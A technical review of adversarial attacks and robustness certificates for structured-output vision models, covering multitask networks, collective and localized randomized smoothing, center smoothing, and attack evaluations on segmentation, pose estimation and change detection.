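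The paper presents the theorem as a formal explanation of earlier findings that segmentation networks are more robust than classifiers, but the theorem supports a narrower conclusion.

The first is the averaging. The average loss rises by εs/√M, but the total loss rises by M times as much, or εs√M. Adding outputs therefore increases the total damage while reducing the average damage per output. An attacker who cares about only one output can ignore the rest and raise its loss by ε‖uᵢ‖, which does not contain M. When two outputs have opposed gradients, the gradients cancel in the average and the formula gives a vulnerability of zero, but the attacker can still make either output wrong.

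The theorem's assumption that the gradients have zero mean is also doubtful. Mao and colleagues justify it by saying that the model has converged, but convergence makes the average gradient zero with respect to the weights, not the input, as the theorem requires. If the outputs' input gradients have a common mean of length a, the vulnerability never falls below εa, however many outputs there are.

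The theorem also holds only for a budget close to zero. With a larger budget, the attacker takes many steps and recomputes the gradient after each, and outputs whose gradients conflict at the original image may no longer conflict after a few steps. Finally, the theorem keeps s fixed as the number of outputs changes. A pixel's loss in a segmentation network may have a much larger or smaller gradient than an image classifier's loss, so the theorem alone can't establish which network is harder to attack.

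### Adding tasks to a model

Mao and colleagues also trained models to do several tasks at once, such as labelling pixels, estimating depth and reconstructing the input image. The tasks share most of the model's layers, but each has its own decoder. The experiments attack either the joint loss of all the tasks or the loss of a single task. The theorem doesn't cover single-task attacks, so any gain in robustness against them must come from what the shared layers learned in training.

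The table shows their Cityscapes results at a small budget, with intersection over union (IoU) in per cent. The first two rows come from a larger network than the last two.

| Tasks attacked | Measure | One task, no attack | One task, attacked | Several tasks, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Segmentation IoU (higher is better) | 44.77 | 15.75 | 16.36 |
| All | Depth error (lower is better) | 1.82 | 6.81 | 5.81 |
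| Segmentation only | Segmentation IoU, under Houdini | 48.58 | 5.04 | 6.24 |
| Depth only | Depth error, under PGD with momentum | 1.80 | 12.04 | 10.72 |

Most of these gains are small compared with the damage from the attacks. The Houdini attack removed about 90% of the single-task network's IoU and 87% of the multitask network's. Multitask training also helped a little when combined with adversarial training, raising IoU under Houdini from 17.05 to 19.45.

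The gains were larger on Taskonomy, a collection of indoor photographs with labels for many vision tasks. Mao and colleagues paired each of 11 main tasks with each of the 10 others and attacked only the main task, using PGD with an L∞ budget of 4/255. The second task improved the main task's performance under attack in 90 of 110 pairs, by 10.23% on average. Segmentation improved with every second task. Its IoU under attack was 13.36 when the model was trained on segmentation alone, 13.78 when 3D keypoints were added and 19.32 when depth was added instead. Image reconstruction became slightly worse on average.

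The count of 90 is inflated because Mao and colleagues trained each pair with two different weights on the second task and kept the more robust model. If the second task had no effect and results varied only by chance, the better of two runs would beat a single baseline run two times in three, or in about 73 of 110 pairs. The gap between 73 and 90 is probably real, but there are only 11 baseline runs, each compared with ten pairs, so one baseline run that scored low by chance could account for several of the improvements.

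### "Promises and illusions"

*Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning: Promises and Illusions* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2021) repeated the study with 935 models on the same 11 tasks. It confirmed the earlier result for L2 attacks. Under L∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255, extra tasks did not reliably help, whether the attacker targeted one task or all of them. Larger networks did worse. When the attacker targeted one task, 80% of the multitask models built on two large networks, ResNet50 and ResNet152, were more vulnerable than the same network trained on that task alone.

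The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Mao and colleagues used half the budget, a small network and a tuned weight for the second task. Ghamizi and colleagues weighted all tasks equally and found the protection unreliable only at budgets above 4/255.

The norm may also explain part of the difference. Mao and colleagues proved their theorem for the L2 norm "without loss of generality", but their attacks used L∞. For an L∞ attack, the first-order change in loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values in the gradient. If the outputs read different pixels, their gradients do not overlap and cannot cancel, so the sum for the average loss is the average of the separate sums and does not shrink as M grows. Overlapping gradients with opposite signs still cancel under L∞, so the benefit depends on the model.

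Ghamizi and colleagues argue that the vulnerability of each task matters more than the number of tasks. They prove an upper bound on how much a new task can add to a model's vulnerability. The bound depends on the new task's gradient and the longest existing gradient, not on the number of tasks. For example, three tasks with uncorrelated gradients of length 1 have an average gradient of length √3/3, or 0.58. Adding a fourth task of the same kind lowers this to 0.50. If the fourth task's gradient instead has length 5, the average rises to √28/4, or 1.32, and the model is more than twice as vulnerable as before. The original theorem excludes this case by assuming that all the gradients have the same distribution.

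Both groups saw this happen. In the experiments of Mao and colleagues, the joint gradient became shorter with each added task except depth estimation, whose outputs have no upper limit. Ghamizi and colleagues attacked models trained on five tasks, targeting first one task, then two, and so on. Vulnerability often went up, mainly when they added segmentation to the targets.

They then tried to repair the defence by tuning the weights of the tasks in the training loss, but this caused gradient masking and left the model as easy to fool as before. With depth as the second task, a PGD attack on segmentation raised the error by 86% with equal weights and 52% with tuned weights. Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, raised it by 91% and 92% respectively.

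Choosing the right second task worked better, but not for every main task. Under Auto-PGD, the error in predicting which way surfaces face rose by 19 times its normal value when the model had only that task, and by 13 times when it also did segmentation. The error in predicting edges where one object hides another rose by 82 times with that task alone, and by 135 to 172 times with any of the four second tasks. A follow-up paper, *GAT* (Ghamizi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), uses auxiliary tasks within adversarial training instead of relying on them alone.

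### Sharing layers makes outputs fail together

Correlation between outputs comes partly from the layers they share. *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect on NYUv2, another set of indoor scenes, with segmentation, depth and surface direction as the tasks. They attacked one task at a time and divided the average harm to the other two by the harm to the target. For attacks on segmentation, this ratio was 0.02 when the tasks had separate networks and 0.46 when they shared the whole main network. It rose from 0.08 to 0.15 for attacks on depth, and from 0.17 to 0.53 for attacks on surface direction.

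They also found that simply adding the tasks' losses gives a poor joint attack. The segmentation gradient dominated the sum, so the attack did little more than an attack on segmentation alone. Their method divides each task's gradient by its current loss before adding. With PGD on the fully shared NYUv2 model, this increased the average relative harm across tasks from 59% to 89%. An experiment that uses only the plain sum may therefore overestimate how well a multitask model resists a joint attack.

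Zhang and colleagues conclude that sharing layers improves accuracy but weakens robustness, and the journal version, *Attacking all tasks at once using adversarial examples in multi-task learning* (2025), keeps that conclusion. Their figures for total harm are mixed. On NYUv2, their balanced attack caused 73% harm to separate networks and 89% to the fully shared model. On Taskonomy, it caused 274% harm to separate networks and 196% to the shared model. (Harm can exceed 100% because measures such as depth error have no upper limit.) Shared layers make an attack on one task spill over to others, but they don't always make the whole model easier to attack.

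Conflicts between gradients still appear in newer models. *Bridging the Task Gap* (2025) attacks CLIP, which matches images with text, and models derived from it for finer-grained tasks. Optimising one perturbation for both weakened its effect on CLIP, because the finer-grained task dominated the gradient. Another way of combining the two produced images that fooled both models, so the conflict hindered one method but did not rule out a joint attack.

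A defender can also deliberately design a system so that an attacker has to fool all of its outputs instead of just one. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the results of an object detector and an instance segmentation model and treats disagreement as a sign of an attack. To avoid detection, an attacker has to fool both models in a consistent way. The paper leaves open whether using more than two tasks would improve detection, and cites Ghamizi and colleagues' finding that adding a vulnerable task may make things worse.

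### From attacks to certificates

The results of all these experiments depend on the strength of the attack, as the Auto-PGD results show. A robustness certificate avoids this problem by proving that no perturbation within a given budget can change an output.

Most certificates for structured models use randomised smoothing. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the original model on each and returns the most common label. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability q, no change to the input with an L2 norm below σΦ⁻¹(q) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and q = 0.9, this bound, called the certified radius, is 0.32. Developers estimate q from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate holds only with high probability.

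The obvious way to extend certification to segmentation is to certify each pixel separately. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes such a method by Fischer and colleagues, later known as SegCertify. The method labels each pixel whose top class has a probability above a threshold and abstains on the rest. But with a 0.1% chance of error on each of 100,000 pixels, about 100 certificates could be wrong. Requiring every certificate to be correct at once takes much stronger evidence for each pixel, and *Center Smoothing* notes that this often leaves uncertain pixels in large images.

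### Why counting outputs one by one is too pessimistic

Even with perfect estimates of q, counting the certified pixels understates the robustness of the whole output. The naive count asks of each output whether some permitted input could change it. This lets the attacker use one altered image against the first pixel and a different one against the second. A collective certificate requires the same image for all. Write 1[…] for a quantity that is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, fₙ for output n, yₙ for its original value, and x′ for any permitted input. Then

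Σₙ min_{x′} 1[fₙ(x′) = yₙ] ≤ min_{x′} Σₙ 1[fₙ(x′) = yₙ]

The left side is what the naive count estimates, and the right side is the number of outputs that survive the worst single input.

If a model has two outputs that depend on separate sets of pixels, an attacker might need to change three of an output's pixels to flip it and be allowed five changes in total. Five changes are enough to flip either output, so the naive count, which treats each output separately, certifies neither. Flipping both takes six changes, so at least one output always stays unchanged, and the collective certificate is one out of two. With 100 such outputs and a budget of 30 changes, the naive count is still zero, while the collective count is 90.

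The gain requires the outputs to depend on separate pixels. If the two share a single pixel, an attacker can change that pixel and two more for each output, five in total, and both outputs may fail. Like the theorem of Mao and colleagues, a collective certificate protects a share of the outputs but no particular one. An attacker can still change the first output by changing three pixels.

Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, a paper first published in 2021, calculate the collective count by optimising how the attacker spends the budget. Suppose the certificate for output n on its own fails once the attacker makes pₙ changes in its receptive field, the part of the input that the output depends on. Let bⱼ be the number of changes at location j, and let tₙ be 1 if output n may have failed and 0 otherwise. The calculation maximises

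Σ tₙ, subject to Σ_{j in field of n} bⱼ ≥ pₙ · tₙ for every n, and Σ bⱼ ≤ B

where B is the whole budget. Subtracting the maximum from the number of outputs gives the certificate. Whole-number problems of this size are slow to solve, so Schuchardt and colleagues allow fractions, which can only help the imagined attacker and so keeps the guarantee valid. In the two-output case, the fractional answer is that up to 5/3 outputs may fail and at least 1/3 survives. Since a third of an output cannot survive alone, the true number is at least one.

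They tested the method on graph neural networks, which label the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. In their models, each label depends only on nodes within two links, so most pairs of labels have separate receptive fields. For an attacker who deletes words from the descriptions of the 2,110 papers in Citeseer, the average certified budget rose from 7.18 deletions under the naive count to 351.73. For added words, with a different method of certifying single nodes, it rose from 17.12 to 971.36.

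Both calculations use the same certificates for single nodes, and an attacker who concentrates on one neighbourhood can still exceed them after a few changes, so these large ratios do not mean that any single label withstands 351 deletions. The calculations differ because the naive count lets the attacker make all 351 deletions in every neighbourhood at once.

The method helps little when every output depends on the whole input. Schuchardt and colleagues point out that an attacker who may add links to a graph can connect any two nodes, so every receptive field is potentially global. Most modern segmentation networks have the same problem, since each pixel's label can in principle depend on any part of the image.

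### Localised smoothing for segmentation

A segmentation network can use the whole image to label a pixel, but it usually relies mostly on the area around that pixel. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, designed a certificate for this weaker kind of locality. They divide the image into a grid and smooth each cell's labels separately, adding a little noise to the cell itself and more to distant cells. The weak local noise keeps the labels accurate, and the strong distant noise guarantees that they hardly depend on distant parts of the image.

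For Gaussian noise with standard deviation s_d at input value d, output n keeps its label as long as

Σ_d (x′_d − x_d)² / s_d² < (Φ⁻¹(qₙ))²

A change therefore counts less where the noise is stronger. Consider an image with two halves and one output for each. Each output's noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 in its own half and 1 in the other, and q is 0.9 for both. The right-hand side is then 1.64. The attacker can reach this value for one output with a change of L2 size 0.26 in that output's half. The smallest change that reaches it for both outputs in a single image is spread over both halves and has L2 size 0.36. For budgets between these sizes, the naive count certifies neither output and the collective certificate guarantees one. The ratio of the sizes is 1.39, close to the √2 for two orthogonal outputs in the linear example.

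One test of localised smoothing used a U-Net and 100 images from Pascal VOC, a standard segmentation dataset. Cutting each image into four and segmenting the quarters separately made the network strictly local. Localised smoothing then gave the same IoU as SegCertify, with an average certified radius up to 22.4 percentage points larger.

The results were closer with the ordinary U-Net and a grid of 15 cells. One pair of settings had nearly the same average certified radius (0.25 with localised smoothing and 0.24 without), but localised smoothing had an IoU 6.1 percentage points higher. Much of the benefit came from the shared budget. In one example, the localised certificates gave no guarantee beyond a budget of 0.45 when counted one by one, but combining them raised the limit to 1.15.

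The method takes a lot of computation, however, because each of the 15 cells needs its own set of noisy images. When Schuchardt and colleagues gave SegCertify the same total number of images, it did better at most settings, and localised smoothing kept an advantage only for some of the most accurate models. They conclude that U-Net is local enough for the method to help, but not enough to make up for the extra sampling it needs.

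The certified budgets are also small compared with those in attack experiments. In a colour image of 250 by 250 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 1.15 spread evenly changes each value by about 0.003, less than one step of an 8-bit image. The L∞ budget of 4/255 that Mao and colleagues used permits an L2 change of up to 6.8 in the same image. The certificates show that a shared input limits the attacker, but they do not establish what happens at the larger budgets where attacks on segmentation networks do most of their damage.

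### Certifying the distance between outputs

Counting unchanged parts makes sense for pixels and nodes but not for a bounding box, whose coordinates may all shift slightly without harm. *Center Smoothing* works with any kind of output that has a suitable distance between two outputs. It runs the model on many noisy copies of the input, finds the smallest ball under that distance that contains at least half of the outputs, and returns the ball's centre as the smoothed output.

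The proof of its guarantee is short. Let c be the smoothed output for the original input x, and c′ the smoothed output for an altered input x′. Suppose that, for every permitted x′, more than half of the outputs for noisy copies of x′ lie within distance R of c.

1. The smallest ball with at least half of the outputs for x′ has its centre at c′. Its radius is at most R, because the ball around c already contains more than half.
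2. One ball contains more than half of the outputs and the other at least half, so some output z lies in both.
3. By the triangle inequality, the distance from c to c′ is at most the distance from c to z plus the distance from z to c′, which is at most 2R.

The defender finds R from the original input alone. If a ball contains a share p of the outputs for noisy copies of x, it contains at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) of the outputs after a perturbation of size ε. This share is sure to stay above one half if the ball originally contains more than 84% of the outputs when ε equals σ, or more than 97.7% when ε is twice σ. Finding the exact centre can be very slow, so the method instead picks the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. This weakens the bound from 2R to 3R.

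The rule for classifiers is a special case in which the distance is 0 for equal labels and 1 for different ones. A ball of radius zero then contains a single label, and requiring that label to keep more than half of the probability gives the certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(q). A structured output also allows a partial guarantee, in which the output may change but only by a limited amount.

In 2021, *Center Smoothing* tested this on a face detector, using one minus intersection over union as the distance. For L2 budgets from 0.1 to 0.5, the median guarantee over fifty test images was that the box would overlap the original smoothed box by at least 80%. Certifying one image took one to three minutes. The method also worked for an image generator, but the bound grew from 3R to 10R because the distance used there, a measure of how similar two images look, satisfies only a weaker form of the triangle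 inequality. The guarantee only limits how far the output can move, so the original box may itself be wrong.

Center smoothing is general, but it performs worse than more specific methods where those exist. In the strictly local U-Net experiment, SegCertify and localised smoothing both gave better combinations of accuracy and certified radius.

More recent work certifies quantities closer to the measures people use to judge these models. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) bounds how many pixels an attacker with a given budget can cause the model to misclassify. It extends the method to the share of an object's pixels that the model misses and to a class's intersection over union.

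A shared attack also helps the defender when outputs are not structured. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) considers an attacker who tampers with the training data instead of the input. The paper gives a collective certificate for a group of test inputs to an ordinary classifier, then extends it to text by treating each generated word or word fragment as a classification. The classifier returns only one label per input, but the attacker has to fool it on all the inputs with the same poisoned training set, and so must divide a budget among them, as someone attacking the predictions for a hundred pixels must do with one image.

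## Segmentation and pose: a label for every pixel

The training loss for a segmentation network is usually a sum of per-pixel cross-entropy losses, which an attacker can use as directly as a classifier's loss. The decoder only picks the highest-scoring class at each pixel. So neither a missing gradient nor a complicated decoder can explain why many researchers came to regard segmentation as harder to attack.

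The evidence for that view came mostly from failed attacks. *SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) recounts that in two early studies, adversarial examples for segmentation transferred poorly between networks or between different scales of the same image. Later work made them transfer. Networks also kept part of their accuracy under attacks of a few steps, and some networks trained partly on adversarial examples seemed to gain robustness with almost no downside. Mao and colleagues offered their square-root theorem to explain why segmentation looked so robust.

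### Eight architectures and ten steps

One of those early studies, Arnab, Miksik and Torr's *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), was the first large comparison of segmentation networks under attack. They tested eight architectures on 346 images from Pascal VOC and 500 street scenes from Cityscapes. Because the networks differed in accuracy before any attack, they reported the IoU ratio, which is a network's IoU on adversarial images divided by its IoU on clean ones. A network whose IoU falls from 70% to 14% has a ratio of 20%.

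Arnab and colleagues used FGSM and an iterative version of it, with budgets from 0.25/255 to 32/255. Each attack had an untargeted form and a targeted form, which pushed every pixel's prediction toward the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. The iterative attacks were short, with ten steps at a budget of 8/255. They set the number of steps as Kurakin and colleagues had in a study of classifiers.

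Even so, the attacks did a lot of damage. The targeted iterative attack at 8/255 left DeepLab v2, the most robust network in the study, with 21.5% of its original IoU. Every network lost at least 9% of its IoU at a perturbation of 0.25/255, which usually disappears when the image is saved with 8-bit values.

The study included no classifier, so it can't show that segmentation is harder to attack. It compared its results only with published findings on classifiers, some of which did not hold for segmentation. Mądry and colleagues had found that small classifiers were the most vulnerable. But on Cityscapes, E-Net (1.5 MB of weights) was about as robust as Dilated-Net (513 MB). Dilated-Net even became slightly more robust without the module that gathers context from a wider area.

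Single-step attacks were also unexpectedly strong on Cityscapes. At 32/255, FGSM left PSPNet with 2.5% of its IoU there, compared with 27.9% on Pascal VOC, and at large budgets it beat the iterative attack. By the criteria of Athalye and colleagues, a single-step attack beating an iterative one suggests that the iterative attack is not working properly. But the iterative attack was targeted and FGSM was not, so part of the difference may be because targeted attacks are harder.

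Some of DeepLab v2's robustness came from processing each image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size and keeping the most confident prediction at each pixel. When Arnab and colleagues attacked only the full-size branch, its IoU ratio fell to 15.5%, but the same perturbation left the half-size branch at 96.9%. They then computed the attack through all three branches together, which reduced each to between 17% and 20%. The poor transfer between scales therefore gave little protection against an attack that targeted every scale.

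Random changes to the input gave a similar result. When the network recompressed each image as a JPEG of random quality, an attack that ignored this step left an IoU of 47.7%. An attack that averaged the gradient over ten random compressions left 19.7%, not much more than the 15.5% left without compression.

### Random fields as gradient masking

Arnab and colleagues also tested a model that scores the whole label map jointly. A dense conditional random field (CRF) gives a higher score to label maps in which nearby or similarly coloured pixels share a label. Mean-field inference approximates the highest-scoring map by giving each pixel its own class probabilities and repeatedly adjusting them to fit those of the other pixels. CRF-RNN performs these adjustments in a final layer on top of FCN8s, a version of Long and colleagues' network, so comparing the two shows what the CRF contributes.

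CRF-RNN was clearly more robust than FCN8s to untargeted attacks, both single-step and iterative. Robustness went together with confidence. The top class had an average probability of 99.1% in CRF-RNN and 95.2% in FCN8s, because mean-field inference tends to produce overconfident predictions. Arnab and colleagues also varied the strength of the random field's smoothing and found that stronger smoothing did not give more robustness. This is evidence against the natural explanation that adversarial perturbations look like fine-grained noise and the random field smooths them away.

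Confidence weakens an untargeted attack by shrinking the gradient of the cross-entropy. The gradient with respect to the correct class's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability of the correct class. It is −0.048 for a probability of 95.2% and −0.009 for 99.1%, about five times smaller. Pixels with a probability near 1 therefore contribute almost nothing, and the few uncertain or already wrong pixels largely determine the direction of the attack. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so shrinking every pixel's contribution equally would make no difference. The attack is probably weaker because of this imbalance and because some gradients are so small that the computer rounds them to zero.

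Arnab and colleagues found two ways around the random field:

- They computed the FGSM perturbation on FCN8s, which has no random field, and applied it to CRF-RNN. This did more damage than attacking CRF-RNN directly, although the direct attack had full access to the model.
- They ran targeted attacks. The loss for the least likely class is large even when the network is confident, so the gradient stays strong. CRF-RNN and FCN8s then hardly differed in robustness.

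An attack with less access that beats a white-box attack is one of the signs of gradient masking. The pattern was the same for DeepLab v2, where the random field is a separate processing step after the network, so it does not depend on training the two together. (One sentence in the paper's discussion denies that random fields give any robustness to *untargeted* attacks. The experiment and the conclusion both report the opposite, so the word is probably a slip for "targeted".)

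This is a rare case where the same network can be tested with and without joint scoring, and the joint scoring itself gave no protection. The apparent gain in robustness came from overconfident probabilities, which classifiers can also have. Arnab and colleagues compare the effect to defensive distillation, a defence that made classifiers more confident and so shrank their gradients.

### Directing the attack at the remaining pixels

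An attack on the summed cross-entropy, as described earlier, can keep raising the loss on pixels that are already wrong. These pixels matter least to the attacker, but they tend to have the most influence on the next step because their gradients are larger. In a two-class model, the gradient of one pixel's loss with respect to its logits has length √2 · (1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. This length is 0.014 when p is 99% and 1.40, or 99 times as much, when p is 1%.

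SegPGD, the attack proposed by Gu and colleagues, splits the loss into two sums and weights them differently:

L = (1 − λ) · Σ (loss of correct pixels) + λ · Σ (loss of wrong pixels), with λ = (t − 1) / 2T

Here t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. In an attack of 100 steps, wrong pixels have no weight at first, a third of the weight of correct pixels at step 51, and almost equal weight at the end. Gu and colleagues found that ignoring wrong pixels throughout worked less well, because some of them became correct again. With the same number of steps, SegPGD reduced IoU further than PGD.

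*CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) replaces this division into right and wrong with a continuous weight. It multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the pixel's predicted probabilities and the correct label, written as a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. With two classes, the weight is 0.99 when the correct class has a probability of 90% and 0.11 when it has 10%. The method also works for outputs that are not simply right or wrong, such as optical flow, which estimates how far each pixel moves between two video frames.

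In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) combine three attacks with different losses into an ensemble called SEA. One loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the prediction and the correct label. It cannot exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.69 at any pixel, and its gradient approaches zero as the probability of the correct class approaches zero, so pixels that are already badly misclassified have little influence on the attack. Another loss is masked cross-entropy, which counts only the pixels that are still classified correctly.

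The remaining loss is aimed at mean IoU (mIoU), the average of the IoU over all classes. Researchers usually compute each class's IoU over the whole test set, so an attacker who works on one image at a time cannot optimise it directly. Croce and colleagues instead use an upper bound. If TP is the number of pixels of a class that the network labels correctly, FN the number it misses and FP the number it wrongly assigns to the class, then

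IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN) ≤ TP / (TP + FN)

The denominator on the right is the number of pixels that truly belong to the class, which no attack can change. The bound is therefore a sum over correct pixels, each weighted by one over the size of its class. If a class has 1,000 pixels and the network finds 600 of them but wrongly adds 200 others, the IoU is 0.5 and the bound is 0.6. Intersection over union does not itself split into a sum over pixels, but that hardly hinders the attacker here, because bringing the bound to zero also brings the IoU to zero.

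The table gives results from Croce and colleagues for one architecture on Pascal VOC, with every attack limited to 300 steps. Each cell shows pixel accuracy and then mIoU, in per cent. Without an attack, the normally trained network scored 93.4 and 77.2, and the adversarially trained one scored 92.7 and 75.9.

| Training | Budget | CosPGD | SegPGD | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.5/255 | 46.9 / 24.0 | 43.0 / 18.6 | 31.1 / 8.6 |
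| Normal | 1/255 | 17.2 / 8.1 | 12.9 / 4.2 | 4.9 / 0.6 |
| Adversarial | 4/255 | 89.0 / 65.6 | 88.7 / 64.8 | 88.6 / 64.9 |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 77.8 / 47.3 | 74.2 / 41.4 | 71.7 / 34.6 |
| Adversarial | 12/255 | 56.6 / 26.4 | 45.3 / 15.8 | 28.1 / 5.5 |

The normally trained network mislabels 95% of pixels when the attacker may change each colour value by one 8-bit step (1/255). The adversarially trained network holds up well at 4/255, and the choice of attack hardly matters there. At 12/255 the choice matters a great deal, because the network has little robustness left but a weaker attack would make it look substantially robust.

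The papers disagree about which weighting is best. Agnihotri and colleagues report that CosPGD clearly outperforms SegPGD, but in tests by Croce and colleagues, SegPGD lowered pixel accuracy more than CosPGD did in all 18 combinations of network and budget. Masked cross-entropy, which ignores pixels the model already misclassifies, beat SegPGD in 15 of the 18, although Gu and colleagues advised against ignoring those pixels. Differences in the number of steps and the method for setting step size may explain some of the disagreement.

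Croce and colleagues trained the adversarially trained network in the table starting from an ImageNet classifier that was already robust. This gave better results than ordinary adversarial training and took as little as a sixth of the training time. A segmentation network can therefore get at least some of its robustness from a classifier.

### "Robust" segmenters under stronger attacks

Several groups had meanwhile published segmentation networks that they described as robust. One of the best-known methods was Xu and colleagues' DDC-AT, which trained on batches with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. When Gu and colleagues attacked a DDC-AT network on Pascal VOC with ordinary PGD, its mIoU was 28.5% after 10 steps and 10.5% after 100. On Cityscapes, a network trained against three-step PGD fell from 28.8% after 10 steps to 4.0% after 100. Gu and colleagues' own training method,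 which used three-step SegPGD, kept 13.0% after 100 steps, and a seven-step version kept 23.1%.

Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, doubted these figures because the networks were almost as accurate on clean images as normal networks, whereas robust classifiers usually lose some clean accuracy. They tested 22 supposedly robust networks at 8/255, running ten attacks on each image and keeping the most damaging result. The ten included a four-attack version of SEA and two attacks of their own. The table shows results for PSPNet, with the clean score first and the score under attack second.

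| Training | VOC accuracy | VOC mIoU | Cityscapes accuracy | Cityscapes mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.9 / 0.0 | 68.9 / 0.0 | 93.1 / 0.0 | 66.3 / 0.0 |
| DDC-AT, half adversarial | 91.4 / 0.0 | 67.5 / 0.0 | 92.8 / 0.0 | 63.9 / 0.0 |
| SegPGD, half adversarial | 88.2 / 0.2 | 51.6 / 0.0 | 91.8 / 0.0 | 59.7 / 0.0 |
| SegPGD, all adversarial | 79.1 / 46.2 | 23.3 / 5.9 | 83.3 / 69.8 | 31.2 / 20.3 |

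When half the images in each training batch were adversarial, every network's accuracy under attack still fell to almost zero. Training only on adversarial images gave some robustness, but the network then lost much of its accuracy on clean images, as robust classifiers do.

Halmosi and colleagues did not repeat the earlier tests exactly. They had to retrain the SegPGD networks, because the originals were not public, and they attacked whole images. The earlier groups attacked overlapping tiles and averaged the predictions where the tiles met, which raises the scores somewhat. Still, the zeros in the table are hard to attribute to these differences. They also show that a shared input gives little protection at this budget, since a single perturbation made practically every pixel in the test images wrong despite any conflicts between the pixels' gradients.

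The networks of Croce and colleagues did much better. The larger of the two that Halmosi and colleagues tested kept 70.6% pixel accuracy under all ten attacks. The smaller one kept an mIoU of 32.8%, close to the 34.6% that Croce and colleagues found for a network of the same design. The dispute here is over which measure to use. Halmosi and colleagues also averaged the mIoU of individual images, and by this measure the smaller network fell from 74.1% to 13.2% under attack.

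The gap comes from small objects. Suppose one image contains a bird of 10,000 pixels and another a bird of 100, and an attack erases the small bird but leaves the large one intact. Over the whole test set, the IoU for birds is 99%, because 10,000 of the 10,100 bird pixels are correct. Averaged by image, it is 50%. In the predictions Halmosi and colleagues examined, attacks deleted small birds and left much of a large one. The background, which makes up 74% of the pixels in the Pascal VOC images, also held up better than the objects. A network under attack can therefore keep a high score over the whole test set while missing most of the smaller objects.

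No single attack was the best against every network, so the choice of attacks matters for newer benchmarks. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) provides a tool for testing many combinations of segmentation network and dataset with FGSM, PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD, and with ordinary image corruptions such as noise and blur. This makes results easier to compare, but Croce and colleagues found that SegPGD and CosPGD can both overestimate robustness considerably, so a network's score under these attacks is only an upper limit on its robustness.

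In January 2026, Song, Zhou and colleagues, in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, still described existing segmentation models as significantly vulnerable. Their attack starts with the pixels whose labels are least certain and spreads to more confident ones, to break up the consistency between neighbouring regions. They report that it is more effective than earlier attacks and that training against it improves robustness. It exploits the relations between pixels, which early researchers on random fields had hoped would be a defence.

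### Pose estimation: from 10 steps to 100

The number of attack steps mattered even more in pose estimation. Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*, attacked several networks that locate the joints of one person, using images from the MPII and COCO datasets. At a budget of 8/255, the least affected network kept about 75% of its original accuracy (the share of joints located correctly) after one step and about 20% after ten. After 100 steps, every network kept less than 5%.

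Kurakin and colleagues had reported that about ten steps were enough to break a classifier completely at this budget. The two-page workshop version by Jain, Shah and colleagues already described the drop between 10 and 100 steps as dramatic compared with classification. Shah and colleagues conclude that pose networks are relatively robust, but the same figures can also be read as showing that breaking a pose network takes more computation but not a larger perturbation. Stopping the attack after ten steps would have made the networks look more robust than they were.

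Shah and colleagues compared their FGSM results for pose networks with Arnab and colleagues' results for segmentation networks. The pose networks lost about 30% of their score, while the segmentation networks lost about 80%. Shah and colleagues did not run a segmentation network or a classifier, and they acknowledge that the pose measure is more lenient than IoU.

The study also makes a better-controlled comparison, between two forms of output from the same main network. Most pose networks, including Hourglass, produce a heatmap of scores for each joint, but some predict the coordinates directly. After ten attack steps at 8/255, the heatmap version kept 17.3% of its score and the direct version 6.8%. Shah and colleagues suggest that the loss for coordinates follows the final measure closely, while the loss for heatmaps does not. If so, the heatmap network has an advantage only when the attacker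 uses its training loss, and Houdini was designed to overcome this mismatch between the loss and the final measure.

The study also includes networks that link joints in different ways. Chained Predictions locates joints one after another, using the positions already found. It was the least robust of the heatmap networks, apparently because an early mistake affects later joints. DLCM, which learns how joints combine into limbs and larger body parts, was the most robust. It kept 21.6% after ten steps, compared with 15.6% and 18.5% for two versions of the Hourglass network it builds on. So linking outputs can make an attack easier or harder, depending on how it is done, though neither design withstood 100 steps.

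Targeted attacks also succeeded but needed more steps. Shah and colleagues chose target poses in which every joint was in the wrong place for the image. After 100 steps at 8/255, about 90% of the predicted joints matched the target. The attacker could thus specify a complete structured output, though a pose has far fewer parts than a segmentation map. The study estimated that a viewer would notice a perturbation of this size about 48% of the time.

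### Attacks that spread between coupled outputs

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (Yu, Xu and Ghamisi, 2026) studies a task whose outputs depend on each other by design. A semantic change detector compares two aerial or satellite images of the same place taken at different times. It produces a land-cover map for each date and a map of where something has changed. The final output combines these maps to show the land cover before and after at each changed pixel and mark the rest as unchanged.

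Yu and colleagues tested six models on four datasets, using PGD with ten steps and a budget of 2/255 for each image. They measured the F-score, which combines the share of reported changes that are right with the share of real changes the model finds. Across the models, the attack reduced the average F-score of the final output from 62–76% to 8–11%. Random noise within the same budget had almost no effect.

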